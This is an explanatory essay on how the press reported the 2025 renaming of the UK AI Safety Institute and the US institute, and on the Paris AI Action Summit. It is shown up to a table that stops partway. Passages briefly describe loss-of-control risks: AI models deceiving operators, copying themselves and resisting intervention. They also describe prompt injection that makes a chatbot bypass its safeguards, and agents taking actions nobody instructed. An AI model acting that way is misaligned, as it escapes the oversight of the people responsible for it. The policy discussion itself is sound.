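# How the press reported the change from "AI safety" to "AI security" in 2025

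## The institutes, the summits and the words "safety" and "security"

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and researches how to make them safer. Britain launched the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute on 14 February, keeping the abbreviation AISI, and in June the US Commerce Department turned the American body into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The first of the international AI summits was called the AI Safety Summit, but later ones had other titles.

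Journalists and the people they quoted disagreed about whether governments were giving up on addressing the risks of AI, choosing some risks over others, or only changing the institutes' names. Which account is right depends a good deal on what the institutes were originally for.

### Two testing bodies without powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute in a speech to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. UKAuthority reported that he wanted it to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee, dates the speech to 26 October 2023. A week after the speech, the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described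 the extreme end of the range as humanity losing control of AI completely, which the government thought very unlikely but still included in the institute's remit.

Most earlier British policy had dealt only with the more immediate risks in that range. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes a House of Commons committee worrying about biased systems in 2016 and a House of Lords committee deciding in 2018 that the real risks were far more mundane than superintelligence. The national AI strategy of 2021 left catastrophic risk to a section at the end. The argument shifted after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. When Sunak mentioned bias and extreme risk in the same sentence, he was putting an old British concern beside a newer one, and in 2025 the government disowned the concern about bias.

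The full plan is in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper that ministers presented to Parliament on 2 November. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would evaluate models, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Early evaluations would probably cover four areas, which the government expected to expand:

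- Dual-use capabilities, meaning the help a model could give to someone planning a cyberattack, a chemical or biological weapon, or a large disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation, and damage to trust in institutions.
- System safety and security: how well a model's safeguards stand up to people trying to break them, and how well its developer protects the model itself from theft.
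- Loss of control, tested through abilities such as deceiving human operators, self-copying, and adapting to attempts to intervene.

The plan covered security from the start. The government argued that only a state could run evaluations touching on national security, because they require secret knowledge, and it promised to draw on defence and intelligence expertise. The Independent's report on the renaming, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, also noted that crime and security were already part of the institute's work. The boundaries between the plan's areas were loose. Persuasion appears under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts, and disinformation counts as misuse when a hostile group spreads it and as a social harm when it simply accumulates. A government could therefore remove "societal impacts" and still keep some of what the heading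 covered.

The institute had no regulatory powers. The UK government wrote that the institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. It also depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. AI companies had promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, priority access, and ministers could say only that they would seek the same for the institute. Ritchie and colleagues wrote that Britain set up an institute to monitor risks but refrained from regulating the development of the most advanced models. Labour promised to change that when it won the 2024 election, but had not done so when they wrote in 2025.

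The institute did have money and, soon, people. The government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce and promised to continue its 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the need remained. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported having two dozen researchers by February 2024.

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and methods of measurement. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, mainly by evaluating the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and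 provide places for researchers to test emerging risks and deal with "known impacts". Unlike Sunak's sentence, this list does not name bias or loss of control. The original American remit was vaguer about which harms counted, so the renaming is harder to judge from the remit alone.

The American institute could not compel companies either. Under agreements made in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI let it evaluate their models, and in Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed testing "before widespread deployment". In such pre-deployment testing, a government body examines a model before the developer releases it. NIST described the evaluations as collaborative, exploratory research across a range of risk areas. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance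 Burke of the Associated Press contrasted the federal road safety agency, which runs cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, with AI companies under President Biden, which shared details of their models voluntarily. The institute was meant to do something like the crash tests, but it had no authority to prescribe anything afterwards.

The American body has since changed its name a second time. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report of 12 October 2026 carried by CNA, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News explained that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is also now titled *Super intelligence*.

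### Four summits

The summits brought together heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers. Twenty-seven countries attended the summit at Bletchley Park, north of London. Each later host chose its own title for its summit.

| Place | Date | Official name | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom |
| Seoul | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
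| Paris | February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | India |

The summit series replaced "safety" in its title with the city's name at Seoul, nine months before the Paris summit, where the word is commonly said to have been swapped for "action". Few would call Seoul a retreat on that account. As it opened, the U.S. commerce secretary announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. A meeting can still be largely about safety without the word in its title, which is a reason to be careful with titles as evidence.

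### What the two words mean

Engineers have long distinguished safety from security by whether anyone intends the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so as a safety measure Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which lets Bob tell if something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To guard against her, Alice needs a security measure, in this case a code that depends on a secret key.

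In AI, safety is a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain. Security is its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operation. A system can have one without the other. A medical AI may be well protected against data theft and still give worse advice to some patients because its training data were biased. A self-driving car may drive safely in traffic and still be vulnerable to hackers.

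Zhao (2026), who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, cites a shorter definition from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm its environment may do to the system. Zhao wrote the paper, *此安全非彼安全* (its own English title is "Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), because Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Its opening example is the renaming of the British institute. The old and new names, as usually translated into Chinese, share the same key word. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word from public protection and diplomacy, for security.

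In practice, safety and security problems often cause each other. If an attacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes, a security failure has caused a safety failure. The same happens in prompt injection, when someone hides instructions in text that a chatbot will read, and the chatbot follows them, bypasses its safeguards and gives an ordinary user dangerous advice. Safety flaws and safety features can also weaken security. Lin and colleagues point out that propagandists can exploit a predictable bias, which is a safety flaw. Zhao gives the example of an emergency password that engineers add to a machine for safety and that an intruder can then use.

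AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it even harder to separate safety from security. In October 2026 three American agencies, including NIST, published guidance on agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the agencies' distinction between a cybersecurity incident, in which the system is the target, and a "control incident", in which the AI is the source. The agencies accepted that the two can overlap, because a rogue agent may break into someone else's computers. They also decided that an agent acting on a prompt injection counts as instructed, so that case is not a control incident. Loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and cannot be stopped or corrected, is a safety problem by the engineers' test of intent,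 but the harm it does to a third party may look exactly like a hack.

Governments do not use the words as engineers do, which makes the news harder to follow. The British government's 2023 paper defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating almost any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. On that definition, a terrorist's use of a chatbot is a safety matter. The paper defined AI security only as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. A body confined to security in that sense would have no reason to test whether a model helps people make chemical weapons. But The Independent reported that the renamed institute's new "criminal misuse" team would deal with chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In 2025, then, "security" meant national security and crime, which matches neither the engineers' definition nor the government's own from fifteen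 months before.

Some of the disagreement in the coverage probably comes from people meaning different things by the two words. To someone who uses "safety" in the broad sense of 2023, a move to "security" looks like a large cut in scope, while an engineer may see a switch to a different profession. A minister who is thinking of spies and criminals can say, without obvious dishonesty, that the institute had been doing security all along.

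### Three readings and how to test them

A news frame is the choice of what a report stresses and leaves out, which suggests to readers what an event means. Framing does not require a false statement. For example, the British government announced both a new team on crime and a move away from work on bias. A headline about either would be accurate, but the two would leave readers with quite different ideas of what the government had done.

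Accounts of the renamings fall into three groups, though a single article may contain more than one. On the retreat reading, the new name is a sign that a government will do less about the risks of AI. On the narrowing reading, the government has stopped working on some harms, usually societal risks such as bias, discrimination, misinformation and the manipulation of opinion, but continues to work on others. On the relabelling reading, only the name has changed. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary who made the change, took this last position in a statement that UK Parliament published, saying that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". A reporter who quotes a campaigner's fear of retreat does not necessarily endorse it, although putting that fear in the headline comes close.

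Five kinds of evidence can help tell the readings apart, and most have a baseline from 2023 or 2024.

| Evidence | Starting point | Retreat | Narrowing | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | UK: four areas, from bias to loss of control. US: standards and testing for advanced models | Fewer duties across the board | Societal risks go, severe risks stay | The same duties in new words |
| Staff | UK: two dozen researchers in February 2024 | Numbers fall and teams on severe risks break up | Work on bias ends, other teams hold or grow | The same teams carry on |
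| Money | UK: the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding, repeated yearly to 2030 | Cuts | A similar total, spent on fewer subjects | No change that follows the new name |
| Access to models | UK: companies' promises. US: agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Testing before release lapses | Testing continues for chosen risks | Testing continues as before |
| Published work | UK: a promise to share findings with the public | Reports dry up | Reports continue, without the dropped subjects | Reports continue on the same subjects |

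All of this evidence is ambiguous. Totals for staff and money can reveal a retreat, but they are little help in detecting a narrowing, which shows only in how a body divides its people and its budget. They can also change for reasons unrelated to the name, such as general cuts in public spending. Access depends on the companies as much as on the government, so a lapse in testing may reflect a developer's reluctance. Published work is the hardest of the five to interpret, because research on weapons often has to stay secret, and an institute that moved towards national security might publish less while doing more. A lack of publications could then mean either that the institute had retreated or that its work had become too sensitive to print.

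The British paper of 2023 is also a poor guide to how the institute's researchers spent their time, because it described only what the institute would probably do. If the institute did substantial work on bias and discrimination before February 2025, the narrowing reading is at least partly right. If it did very little, Kyle's account is closer to the truth, and the government mostly gave up a promise that it had not been keeping. The papers and test results that the institute published under its old name therefore matter as much as anything that came after.

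Most of the five tests do not apply to the summits, because a summit has no staff or laboratory and examines no models. The two that do apply are its remit, which is the agenda, and its published work, which is the declaration that governments sign or decline to sign at the end.

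## Paris, February 2025: the "AI Action Summit"

A few people noticed when the word "safety" was dropped from the summit's short name at Seoul. The trade site TechInformed used the subheading "Where did the 'safety' go?" for part of its coverage. According to the UK government's programme for the two days, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the word remained only in the longer title of the leaders' session, "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future".

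The agenda grew at the same time. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* listed safety as the first of three priorities, followed by innovation and inclusivity. South Korea's president, Yoon (2024), told the other leaders in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* that he wanted to expand the discussion to both. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, listed the two additions among the summit's achievements.

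*Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, by a researcher at Britain's Institute for the Future of Work, describes a London gathering where many panellists welcomed the dropping of the word "safety" because it left more room to talk about known harms. By then France's event already had something close to its final name. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* called it the "Summit for AI Action" and took the name to mean that the French wanted practical results.

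### Why France chose "action"

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, gave two reasons for the choice in a podcast interview quoted in *From Safety To Action*, a Tech Policy Press article (Neuillé, 2025). The French thought the word "safety" made people concentrate on risks and so kept them from "being on the front foot". They also wanted to show, after two summits, that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

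These reasons suggest different priorities. A host who wants results could demand more on risk, for instance by checking whether companies had kept their promises, while one who finds the word "safety" discouraging probably wants to talk about something else. In an article published on 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened, Neuillé reported that the new name had already worried people in the AI safety community. He took it as a sign of a more growth-oriented agenda.

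Bouverot had been using this language for some time. Axios published *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* in July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and the United States had an AI institute with "safety" in its name. The Trump administration may have affected the mood in Paris, but it did not choose the summit's title.

The official agenda kept some of the risk work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in its track on trust in AI. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists four other tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. For the trust track, the organisers promised to look at AI's effect on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, the manipulation of information, and discrimination, and to take stock of the big AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. Separately,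 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts were to spend half a day rehearsing a crisis.

The description of the trust track omits loss of control, which Sunak had placed at the extreme end of his range of risks in 2023. Otherwise the French plans show little sign of a retreat from safety. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) presented the event as building on the two earlier summits and listed "safe and reliable AI" first among its objectives. A week before the summit, France announced a new body, INESIA, which Neuillé described as its equivalent of an AI safety institute. From these documents alone, a reader would have expected a wider summit, with safety as one of five subjects.

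### What happened to the risk work in Paris

Two pieces of work from the earlier summits were due in Paris. At Seoul, AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's risks by about a hundred experts, came out a week before the summit. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, coordinated it.

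Neither the company frameworks nor the safety report got much attention at the summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli, found that many of the companies had produced their frameworks but that none presented one at the event. They used the stage to show new products instead. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that participants had hastily arranged talks on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around Paris. It said the safety report ended up in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" discussions of risk.

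In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and say the organisers sidelined the scientists who had written the report. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist from Wellington who attended, reports similar complaints from the national safety institutes in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*. He writes that speakers at their workshop called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and said that companies should have presented their safety processes for outsiders to criticise. The French press kit had promised more or less that kind of stocktaking.

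Most of these witnesses wanted a summit about extreme risks, and their disappointment affects their descriptions. But they agree on the facts, and Caroli, whose piece is a general briefing, reports the same gap between the main stage and the rest. People in Paris were still talking about safety, but mostly without the politicians. Caroli counted around a hundred side events over ten days, some of them on loss of control. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University was impressed. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), a set of interviews by the university's institute for human-centred AI, she described the "growing depth and diversity of research in AI safety" and a serious interest in harms that were already happening.

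### A safety winter, or a correction

Caroli gave the least dramatic reading of the new name. She took "action" to mean adoption, since Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract money to France. The French invited more than 1,000 people, whereas the British had capped their summit at 100. The larger guest list made agreement harder but suited a host looking for investors, and Macron announced investment commitments of €109 billion. In his speech he described a European model of AI that would protect intellectual property, creativity and children. Caroli pointed out that he could have named fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the ideas behind the EU's AI law.

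Campos and Touzet were more alarmed. Their phrase "AI safety winter" echoes "AI winter", the field's name for periods when money and interest in AI dried up. They argued that a slump in safety work would come at a bad time because AI was improving fast, research suggested nobody could yet control it reliably, and governments and companies had just begun an investment race that would make the risks worse. One of their examples of this race was the $500 billion Stargate project in the United States.

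As the title of their commentary makes clear, however, they thought governments could still avert the winter they described. They found some hope in the technical work at the side events and in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. They suggested that later summits have two tracks, one for the most advanced models and one for public benefits. If that failed, they wanted a new forum. Their precedent was the 1955 Geneva conference on civil nuclear technology, where Cold War rivals shared technical knowledge, which led to a permanent place to discuss nuclear safety.

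Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint about what he called "boosterism" rests on his view of Bletchley's purpose. In his account, the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 were already working on the wider social questions. Bletchley filled a gap because its participants took seriously the possibility that companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at nearly all mental work. If the summits took up the wider questions too, they would duplicate other forums and leave the extreme risks without a forum of their own. He didn't think the wider agenda had done well in Paris either, since talk of present-day harms was "notably muted".

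Although he criticised the new agenda, he thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit back towards Bletchley's aims. He wanted governments to set up a narrower process instead, covering only the safety and security of the most advanced models, because he thought the Americans would more readily accept something that did not involve regulating the whole economy. The British government made a similar bet when it renamed its institute three days after the summit.

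eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, published the fullest defence of Paris, an article calling the change "not a step back but a leap forward". According to the article, the earlier summits had spent their time on speculative, long-term dangers, while Paris had turned to jobs, consumer protection and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, a shift that the big technology firms would probably dislike. Paris had also given a voice to countries with no advanced AI industry.

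The article makes a fair point about the earlier summits. Only 11 parties signed the Seoul declaration, by Caroli's count, compared with about 60 for the Paris statement. But its case depends on extreme risks being speculative, which critics of the summit disputed, and it does not address the evidence in the safety report. It is also unclear how much the wider agenda achieved. Caroli found few concrete measures in the closing statement: a platform and incubator for public interest AI, some work on energy, and a network of observatories to study jobs. The *AI Action Summit Report* from AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency, summed up the approach to safety as "tools not rules".

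A second group of supporters liked Paris for almost the opposite reason. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, told Nextgov (*Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, 2025) that the tone of previous summits had been "pessimistic and foreboding". Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift". Neither was hoping for action against monopolies. They shared eTrade for all's dislike of the Bletchley agenda, but the two groups were bound to disagree once somebody had to write down what should replace it.

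The Paris summit can be read as narrowing AI safety in the opposite direction from the British government. Paris kept the societal risks, such as damage to jobs and to the reliability of information, and gave up most of the talk about catastrophe. The British government was about to drop work on bias and keep work on weapons and hacking. People who say that "safety" disappeared in February 2025 may therefore be regretting different losses.

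### Vance's sentence

JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on 11 February, during his first foreign trip in office. He said he had not come "to talk about AI safety", which he said had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, and added, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Value the Markets' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* read the first line as a jibe at Kamala Harris, his predecessor, who had spoken at the first summit. Vance later said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* introduced the transcript with those words.

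This was far better material for reporters than Bouverot's remarks on a podcast, because one famous person had put the old word and a new one side by side. Shivaram (2025), in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, opened with the quotation. The programme's host had introduced her by saying that the summits were "becoming less and less about safety". Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* used the line as evidence of "a wider shift" in attitudes to AI risk. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, said in the Stanford HAI interviews that the line captured the summit's tone perfectly.

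None of this was wrong, but it made the new name seem to be Vance's decision. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* made the strongest claim, crediting his speech with having "reset the global dialogue". Yet the French had settled on "action" the year before, and the agenda was finished when Vance arrived. The closing statement was far along too. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states approved endorsing it on the evening of 6 February, five days before he spoke. Caroli got the order right when she wrote that the Trump administration agreed with shifts Macron had proposed.

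Reich also listed more causes than most news reports did. He named French ambition, the lobby for open-source models, and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just produced a leading model at a fraction of the usual cost. Vance's speech expressed a mood that these causes had already helped create.

The Americans may have influenced the text more than the title. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that they insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. The published statement does not mention existential risk, but it refers to the UN several times and includes a passage on AI and the environment.

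Some newsrooms emphasized regulation rather than safety. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), an Associated Press story that Fortune carried, had a headline about the danger of excessive regulation and Vance's promise to cut red tape. This was at least as good a summary of the speech, since Vance spent much of it attacking European law. Semafor, a news site, connected the two subjects by quoting Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who thought that Europeans were reconsidering their rules and that AI "doomers" had been pushed aside for "a sunnier, more optimistic vision".

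### The statement that two governments refused to sign

The summit closed with a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy that the Canadian Prime Minister's office published lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories, while Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) and CSIS count 61 in all. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

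The United States and Britain each had their own reasons for not signing the summit declaration. The public learned of the American reasons second hand. According to Caroli, the administration reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the point about diversity and inclusivity widespread speculation. Fox News reported that it was unclear why either country had not signed.

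Downing Street first said that it had not been able to agree to all parts of the text and would sign only what was in the national interest. OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* noted that Downing Street had not said which parts it objected to. A government spokesperson then told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

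The second objection at least fits the text. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the previous summits. Britain had accepted that limit before, so it can hardly have objected to the absence of military AI. But criminals and terrorists can misuse civil systems, and the statement doesn't mention cyberattacks or help with making weapons. The lack of clarity on governance is harder to accept as a reason for refusing, because the signatories took on few duties and Britain could have signed without giving up much.

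Several outlets told readers that the US and UK had turned down an agreement about safety. Semafor headlined its story *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), although its first sentence correctly described a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Tech.co ran *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, and BGR ran *US and UK refuse to sign AI safety agreement in Paris* (2025). SiliconANGLE used both "safe" and "inclusive" in the headline of *Paris AI Summit* (2025). Hallam (2025), writing for the German broadcaster DW, identified the declaration by city rather than subject in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. The Indian site ThePrint led with what the document asked for in *Paris summit calls for human-centric approach*.

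The text shows how the mistake could happen. "Safe" or "safety" occurs six times in the Canadian copy. Two are in lists of adjectives, such as the wish for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", which Dawn and others quoted. One is in a list of subjects for global reflection, alongside gender equality and linguistic diversity. The other three are in a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", where the signatories commend the work of Bletchley and Seoul and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. As eTrade for all pointed out, diplomats use "note" when they want to stop well short of endorsing something. The only risk the paragraph names is to the integrity of information. It does not mention loss of control, and Knott observed that the signatories did not even mention the International AI Safety Report.

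Calling this a safety declaration was misleading because it made the British refusal look like a rejection of safety. Some of the people most worried about AI wanted governments to refuse. Caroli reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained that the drafters had ignored the consensus on smarter-than-human AI from Bletchley. One possible interpretation, according to Campos and Touzet, was that Britain's refusal showed a willingness "to defend the Bletchley legacy", but the government never gave this as its reason.

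Other British critics wanted the UK to sign. The fact-checking charity Full Fact complained on the day of the refusal in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), and the BBC and the Guardian both reported the complaint.

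## How the British press reported the AI Security Institute

Three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. Several reports were online before he spoke. Sources had given Axios (2025) the new name on Thursday 13 February. Christopher McKeon's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025), written for the Press Association, Britain's national news agency, went up on the Independent's website at one minute past midnight on Friday. David Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), in Fortune, is timestamped the same minute, 7:01 on Thursday evening in New York.

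The matching times suggest an embargo, in which a department sends journalists a text early if they agree not to publish it before a set time. So the first reporters were describing a document rather than a speech, and they had few comments from other people to include. The Press Association included critics' views in its second report, which the radio station LBC posted at 12:44 and The Independent also ran.

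### One release, two accounts of the institute

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* was a press release from the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its title tied the new name to the economy and to the Plan for Change, Labour's set of targets for the current parliament. But the text began with security. The department said that protecting the country and protecting citizens from crime would be "founding principles" of the British approach to AI from that day. It said the new name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Ministry of Defence's science laboratory would help to assess the most advanced models.

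The criminal misuse team would belong to the institute and do research jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The department described only one of the team's tasks in any detail, which was to look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Earlier that month, ministers had announced that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for that purpose. The team was the clearest case of new work in the release, and the critics did not object to it.

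The department then wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but on understanding the most serious risks. This sentence led to most of the news coverage. The department also quoted Kyle, who said "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", although a "renewed focus" would protect people from those who wanted to use AI against British institutions and values. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start.

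Reporters could use the department's announcement to support a story of either change or continuity. The department's own wording suggested change. It said Kyle had "recast" the institute, which was now "revitalised", and it called the day's news a "reset". *UK Shifts AI Focus to Prioritise Crime and Defence*, Tom Quinn's report for the technology site Digit, called the rebranding a "foundational change" in Britain's guiding principles, a reasonable paraphrase of the department's wording. But the two people responsible for the institute said that its work would go on as before.

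The sentence about bias is ambiguous in the same way. "Will not focus" can mean that the institute will stop working on bias or that it never did much work on it. Readers who remembered that Rishi Sunak had put bias first among the harms the institute would explore were likely to see a reversal.

The department also did not mention loss of control, misinformation, manipulation or the wider category of societal impacts. Nearly all its examples involve a person who deliberately uses AI to do harm, which is the usual way to illustrate the word "security". Reporters reached different conclusions about whether the omissions meant anything.

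### From "will not focus" to "drop"

McKeon opened by writing that the institute would "drop its focus on bias and free speech" to concentrate on crime and national security. Further down, he wrote that Kyle "insisted" the work would not change, although the minister's own department, DSIT, had said the agency would not focus on bias. Both statements came from the same press release, but the report makes DSIT's look like evidence against Kyle's.

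McKeon had some reason for this. He reported that crime and security were already part of the institute's remit, but that it "currently also covers" societal impacts, the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the effectiveness of safeguards. He also quoted Sunak's launch speech. These checks were useful, but "currently" gave the impression that the institute would drop all three subjects, when the department had ruled out only bias and free speech.

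LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025) repeated McKeon's agency copy under the same headline three minutes later. The first thing readers of both sites learned about the new institute was therefore that it would drop the work on bias.

Reporters who kept closer to the release softened the contrast but did not remove it. Silicon Republic's *UK’s AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025) covered the partnerships and the new team in order, printed Kyle's assurance, and still reported that the institute would "move away from" bias and freedom of speech. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* kept the department's "will not" and reproduced most of the quotations. Neither mentioned Sunak's remit or quoted a critic. Following the release this closely also framed the story, because it left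 readers with only the official account and little way to tell that anyone disputed Kyle's claim.

Meyer's report went further than the other early news reports. He wrote that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" and that it no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". The first claim extends the department's statement about bias to all societal risks. The second is based only on the release not mentioning loss of control, and Meyer signalled that it was an inference by using the word "appears". He had also asked Hogarth about this.

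Hogarth addressed the point in a statement that day. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of a weekly AI policy newsletter, quoted him as saying that bad actors were not the only threat to security and that the institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". Kyle said something similar to Parliament ten days later. Meyer's inference about loss of control does not match what Hogarth and Kyle said they intended, although he could fairly reply that the release left loss of control out.

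A week later, in an article about the American institute, Fortune (2025) said that Britain had explicitly taken societal issues off its institute's agenda, and gave bias and "AI-fueled" disinformation as examples. The release did not contain the word "disinformation" or anything like it. Meyer had inferred the removal on the Friday, but the article presented it as an explicit government statement.

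Specialist sites on technology and computer security instead took "security" to mean cybersecurity. Ellen Jennings-Trace wrote in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* that the new name signalled "a definite shift towards cybersecurity". She described safety work as wider in scope, because it also covers chatbots' misinformation and the effects of AI on society. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* had the subheading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" and described an institute that would develop strategies against AI cyber threats. Slashdot's *UK Drops 'Safety' From Its AI Body, Inks Partnership With Anthropic* quoted at length a similar TechCrunch account, which said the institute had mainly explored existential risk and bias and would now turn to cybersecurity.

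The idea that the institute was turning to cyber-security was the least accurate of the common readings. Cyber-attacks are only one item in the department's list. Britain already has a National Cyber Security Centre, and the department presented it as a partner whose expertise the institute would draw on. The institute had also been testing how far AI models could help with cyber-attacks well before its name changed, so that work was not new. Infosecurity's own report described the work on sexual images of children, which has little to do with network defence.

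Other sites were sardonic. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described a Labour government "now unburdened by those pesky ethics". The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* summed up the day as "Stops worrying about bias. Cuddles up to US, Anthropic". The Register, as quoted in Si Ying Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, advised readers to enjoy their "biased, racist AI" as long as they kept it away from terrorism and sex crimes.

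The jokes assumed that the change was a retreat. Computing's news paragraph made the broadest claim in any of these reports, that the institute would drop its focus on bias, free speech "and the risks of AI". That cannot be literally true, because the department's own list of AI risks includes chemical weapons. Computing was more sympathetic in its comment beneath the story, where it pointed out that Labour had a fine line to walk, with the economy barely growing and 1.6 million people out of work.

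The reports, all working from the same few hundred words, ended up with quite different institutes:

| Source | What the institute gives up | What it turns to |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly | Nothing stated; it "will not" focus on bias or free speech | The most serious risks of AI |
| Silicon Republic | Bias and free speech | The most serious risks of AI |
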